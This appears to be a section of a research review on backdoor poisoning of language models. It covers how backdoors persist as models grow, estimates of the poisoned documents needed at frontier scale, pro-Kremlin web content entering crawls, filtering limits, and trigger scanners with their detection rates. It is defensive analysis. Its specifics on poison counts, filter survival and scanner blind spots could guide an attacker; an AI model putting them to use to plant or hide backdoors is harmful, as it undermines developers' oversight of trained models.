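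Another possible reason is that larger models are better at carrying out demanding payloads, even if they are no better at retaining the trigger. The two payloads that worked better in larger models after poisoned pretraining, running a command and copying a prompt, both require exact output. Writing gibberish and giving one answer a higher probability than another are much less demanding, and neither effect grew clearly stronger with size after post-training. The distinction makes little difference to a user, but it matters for predicting other attacks because, if so, an easy payload would not become more persistent as models grow.

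The amount of pretraining text per parameter could also have produced the upward trends. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, small models trained on far more text per parameter than large ones. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters constant and found that larger models retained less of the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues held the ratio nearly constant, attack success was highest in mid-sized models. The evidence is thin, but no pretraining experiment with a constant ratio has yet shown persistence rising steadily with size.

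Differences in model size explain the studies' conflicting results less well than they might seem to. Graf and colleagues' models are mostly smaller than the others, so persistence could fall with size up to about one billion parameters and rise after that. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the fraction of the preference that remained rose slightly at all three poison shares in one text format, but it fell in both of the others, so the rise is probably chance. Zhan and colleagues' larger agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, showed no steady trend with size after clean fine-tuning.

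The best evidence would come from planting a malicious command and a company preference in the same models, with several runs at each size. Half of the models could train on a fixed amount of text and half on an amount that grows with size. Researchers would then test both behaviours before and after clean training, in a format the models were already trained on. If larger models kept more of the command but less of the preference, the payload would explain most of the disagreement. If the trend for the command disappeared when the training data grew with the model, the amount of pretraining per parameter would be the more likely cause.

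## How far the results reach the most capable models

The pretraining experiments described so far used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, on 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, some 25,000 times as many. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap to the newest models may be wider.

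Under compute-optimal training, 5 × 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, both about 160 times as many as in the largest experiment. Developers often depart from this ratio and also spend computation on reinforcement learning, but these figures allow a rough extrapolation. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor stayed between 100 and 250. It could therefore have risen or fallen by a factor of 2.5 at most while the models grew 22-fold, or roughly as model size to the power of 0.3. If it kept changing at that maximum rate while models grew another 160-fold, it would rise or fall by a further factor of 4.5.

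| Assumption | Poisoned documents needed at 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|
| The number falls as fast as the results allow | about 20 |
| The number is constant | 100 to 250 |
| The number rises as fast as the results allow | about 1,100 |
| The attack needs a fixed share of 0.0035% | about 850,000 |

The numbers in the first three rows vary widely, but even the highest is hundreds of times lower than a fixed share would require. However, the calculation extrapolates a trend well beyond the model sizes it came from, and it applies only to gibberish output before any post-training.

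### Parameters and capability

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of how capable a model is. Developers also improve models with better data, longer training, reinforcement learning and more computation when the model answers, so a new model can outperform an older one several times its size. Companies often don't publish parameter counts for their closed models, so Bowen and colleagues could not use the GPT models they poisoned to extend their trend across model sizes.

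Most of the studies covered here compare models by size. Within one model family, size and capability usually rise together, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. In a typical case, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) fine-tuned poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The average attack success rate rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. The paper attributes the increase to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise the backdoor. But the larger models also solved more of the programming tasks at their first attempt, and that skill could have helped them produce the payload.

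Bowen and colleagues' regression can't separate size from capability either. It gives every model family its own constant, which removes the differences between older and newer models of the same size that would show whether capability matters. Someone could reanalyse the 24 models using a general benchmark score instead of parameter count. But newer families also tend to have different safety training, so 24 models might be too few for a clear answer.

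A better approach is to vary capability while holding size fixed, and Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment came close to doing this. The model needed about the same number of poisoned batches to learn the German backdoor early in pretraining as it did late. This suggests that the capability gained from longer pretraining has little effect on vulnerability, at least for that payload and over that range of pretraining.

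Capability probably matters more when the payload is difficult, as with the cipher that GPT-4 learned and GPT-3.5 did not. Extra computation at inference time could also matter, because more attempts at a task give a rare payload more chances to appear.

### Text planted on the web

Larger corpora take in more of the web, including pages that someone has altered. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues demonstrated one way to tamper with training data. Many large datasets of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues found that nobody was exploiting this weakness at the time.

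Since then, researchers have documented people filling the web with text that may be meant for language models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

Much of this text never reaches a training corpus. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each release of the archive covers about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only about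 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a particular event could be much higher, especially in languages with less text online.

Sources differ on how certain it is that the Pravda network aims to influence chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the American Sunlight Project write of a "potential intent" to do so, while DFRLab considers that intent almost certain. Chatbots sometimes cite Pravda pages, but this isn't evidence of poisoned training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of deliberate manipulation in a small test of several chatbots, and they attribute the citations to gaps in the information available on some subjects.

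DFRLab tried to test whether a model had trained on such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so DFRLab used older propaganda:

- An article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023, came back almost word for word.
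- Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its text.
- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it had saved empty pages.

DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta had filtered these pages out. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama may have trained on each Doppelgänger article once or twice without being able to recite it. A model that can recite an RT article also doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about the subject.

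DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern and describes models of 13 billion parameters as very large, though they are small by current standards. More importantly, Pravda articles have no trigger, so they compete with everything else written about the same events. Changing a model's account of those events could take far more than 250 articles. DFRLab's claim that only full retraining can repair a poisoned model is also too strong, since a few dozen corrective examples greatly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor.

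### Finding a fixed number of documents in a growing corpus

If a backdoor needs about 250 documents at every scale, a filter can stop it by removing only some of them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few at every model size, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. If an attacker planted 1,000, the filter would have to remove 90%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the corpus.

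False alarms do depend on it. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand:

| Documents in the corpus | Poisoned documents caught, of 250 | Clean documents flagged | Flagged documents for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 225 | 100,000 | about 450 |
| 1 billion | 225 | 1 million | about 4,400 |
| 10 billion | 225 | 10 million | about 44,000 |

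A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses only 0.1% of the data in each case. But a developer who wants to know whether anyone has attacked the corpus, and with what trigger, must look through the flagged documents, which is a hundred times harder in the last row than in the first. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns also get harder as the corpus grows. A strange word that occurs in 250 documents might stand out in a small corpus, but a very large one contains many harmless names and product codes that are just as common.

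The filters that developers already use were not designed to remove poisoned data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters therefore removed most of the poison, but also nearly as large a proportion of the ordinary comment pages. Removing poisoned and clean pages at the same rate gives no protection against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, however, a 5.5% survival rate means that the attacker has to get about 18 times as many into the crawl. To keep that protection while training on more of the web, developers would have to keep their filters as strict, because a looser filter lets through more poison along with the additional clean text.

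Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. This makes sense because a rewriter is meant to preserve a page's meaning, and gibberish has none. The result also suggests that the gibberish backdoor, the easiest kind to study in pretraining, may be among the easiest to remove from the data.

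Checking where a text came from can partly avoid the problem of false alarms, because the developer doesn't have to recognise poison. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that users have added. Such rules work the same way regardless of the size of the dataset, but they also discard honest comments and don't address sites that the attacker owns. For known propaganda networks, DFRLab recommends auditing public archives and removing the material before training. Neither group measured how much poison its proposals would remove.

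Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on the developer inspecting both. Anthropic also says that defences now have to work against a constant number of poisoned samples.

### Scanners that use a model's memory of its poison

If filtering fails, a developer can still examine the trained model. Larger models memorise more of their training data, which is usually a privacy problem but could help here, because the developer may be able to extract the memorised poison from the model.

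Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs generated with different settings. Backdoored models often write out examples from their fine-tuning data, and reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner then tries each string that recurs in these outputs as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output more predictable and less like its normal answers. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

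For a backdoor that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence, these are the detection rates by size:

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |

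The scanner caught 9 of the 12 models below 2 billion parameters and 27 of the 29 larger ones. One would expect this if larger models memorized more of their poisoned data, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The detection rate also doesn't rise steadily with model size, and it depends on more than memorization. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace the five misses mainly to later steps, in which the scanner failed to separate the trigger from the leaked text or to rank it among the top ten.

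The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious burden for a public library with thousands of models. The scanner detected 5 of 6 models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

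It is unclear whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning until the model stopped improving, which gives a model many chances to memorise a small dataset. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments were scattered among billions of tokens. A larger model might remember such documents better than a small one does. Testing the scanner on Souly and colleagues' models would be a natural first step.

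Some backdoors may leave little for the scanner to find even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string. Their own method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. Prompts on which the two models still differ then point towards the trigger.

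For one backdoor, triggered by gushing enthusiasm for a series of novels, the difference on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For prompts close to the trigger, it was about 4 standard deviations above. The second figure matters because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to include something near it than the trigger itself. But the method needs a clean model for comparison. If the trusted model had trained on the same poisoned web pages as the suspect model, both might have the backdoor and show no difference.

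### Other detectors at different sizes

Detectors based on behaviour seem to transfer between model sizes better than those based on weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared both kinds on low-rank adapters for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A behavioural detector with a threshold set on the smaller model flagged every poisoned adapter on the larger one and did not flag the clean one. None of 19 statistics calculated from the weights worked well at 7 billion parameters, even though the same share of poison produced a more reliable backdoor in the larger model. The best statistic caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and that threshold was set on just four clean adapters.

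*SpecGuard* (2026) detects active backdoors while a model is in use. Many developers speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. A clean small model won't predict a backdoor's payload, so the large model rejects more drafts when its backdoor is active. The method worked on several model families. At 32 billion parameters, the largest size in the paper's Qwen tests, the rejection rate changed less because the small model's drafts matched the large one less well even on clean prompts. The method could still tell clean prompts from triggered ones, but this mismatch might grow if the gap between the two models widened further.

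Differences between model families can easily hide any effect of size. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed the outputs of six open models back to them as new prompts, for up to ten rounds, to see whether the backdoor would activate by itself. The backdoor activated in five of the six models, with no clear relation to size. In the two smallest models, both with 3 billion parameters, it activated four times in one and once in the other.

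A defence can also work equally well at every model size even when the attack does not. Larger programming models learned the Verilog backdoor better, but the defence in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* kept the backdoor's success rate below 10% in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The defence uses a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model to process the input, and this model doesn't have to be larger when the protected model is larger.

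Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones, and some used much more poison than an outsider could realistically get into a corpus. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used a model with 360 million parameters and poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning examples, because lower shares had not been enough. The better of its two detection methods raised no false alarms but caught only a quarter of the triggered inputs. These results don't show whether a fainter backdoor in a larger model would be harder to find, or easier because the larger model might represent it more distinctly.

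### What developers and governments have published

Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed will stay nearly constant as models grow. The AI Security Institute says that defending against poisoning will need more work as models become more capable. Both base these statements on models trained for the experiment. Neither organization's announcement reports a poisoning test on a commercial model such as Claude or describes how Anthropic screens its own training data.

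Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a filter would help people get past it, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to check the most capable models. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through a company's service (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, because it works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other kinds.

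A developer could test whether the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant during its next large pretraining run. It could invent several words, link each to a harmless habit such as answering in rhyme, and add 50 documents for one word, 100 for another, 250 for a third and 1,000 for a fourth. Testing the model before and after post-training would show how many documents a backdoor needed and which backdoors survived. The documents would be a negligible part of the corpus, and the developer could publish the results without disclosing the model's size or its filters.
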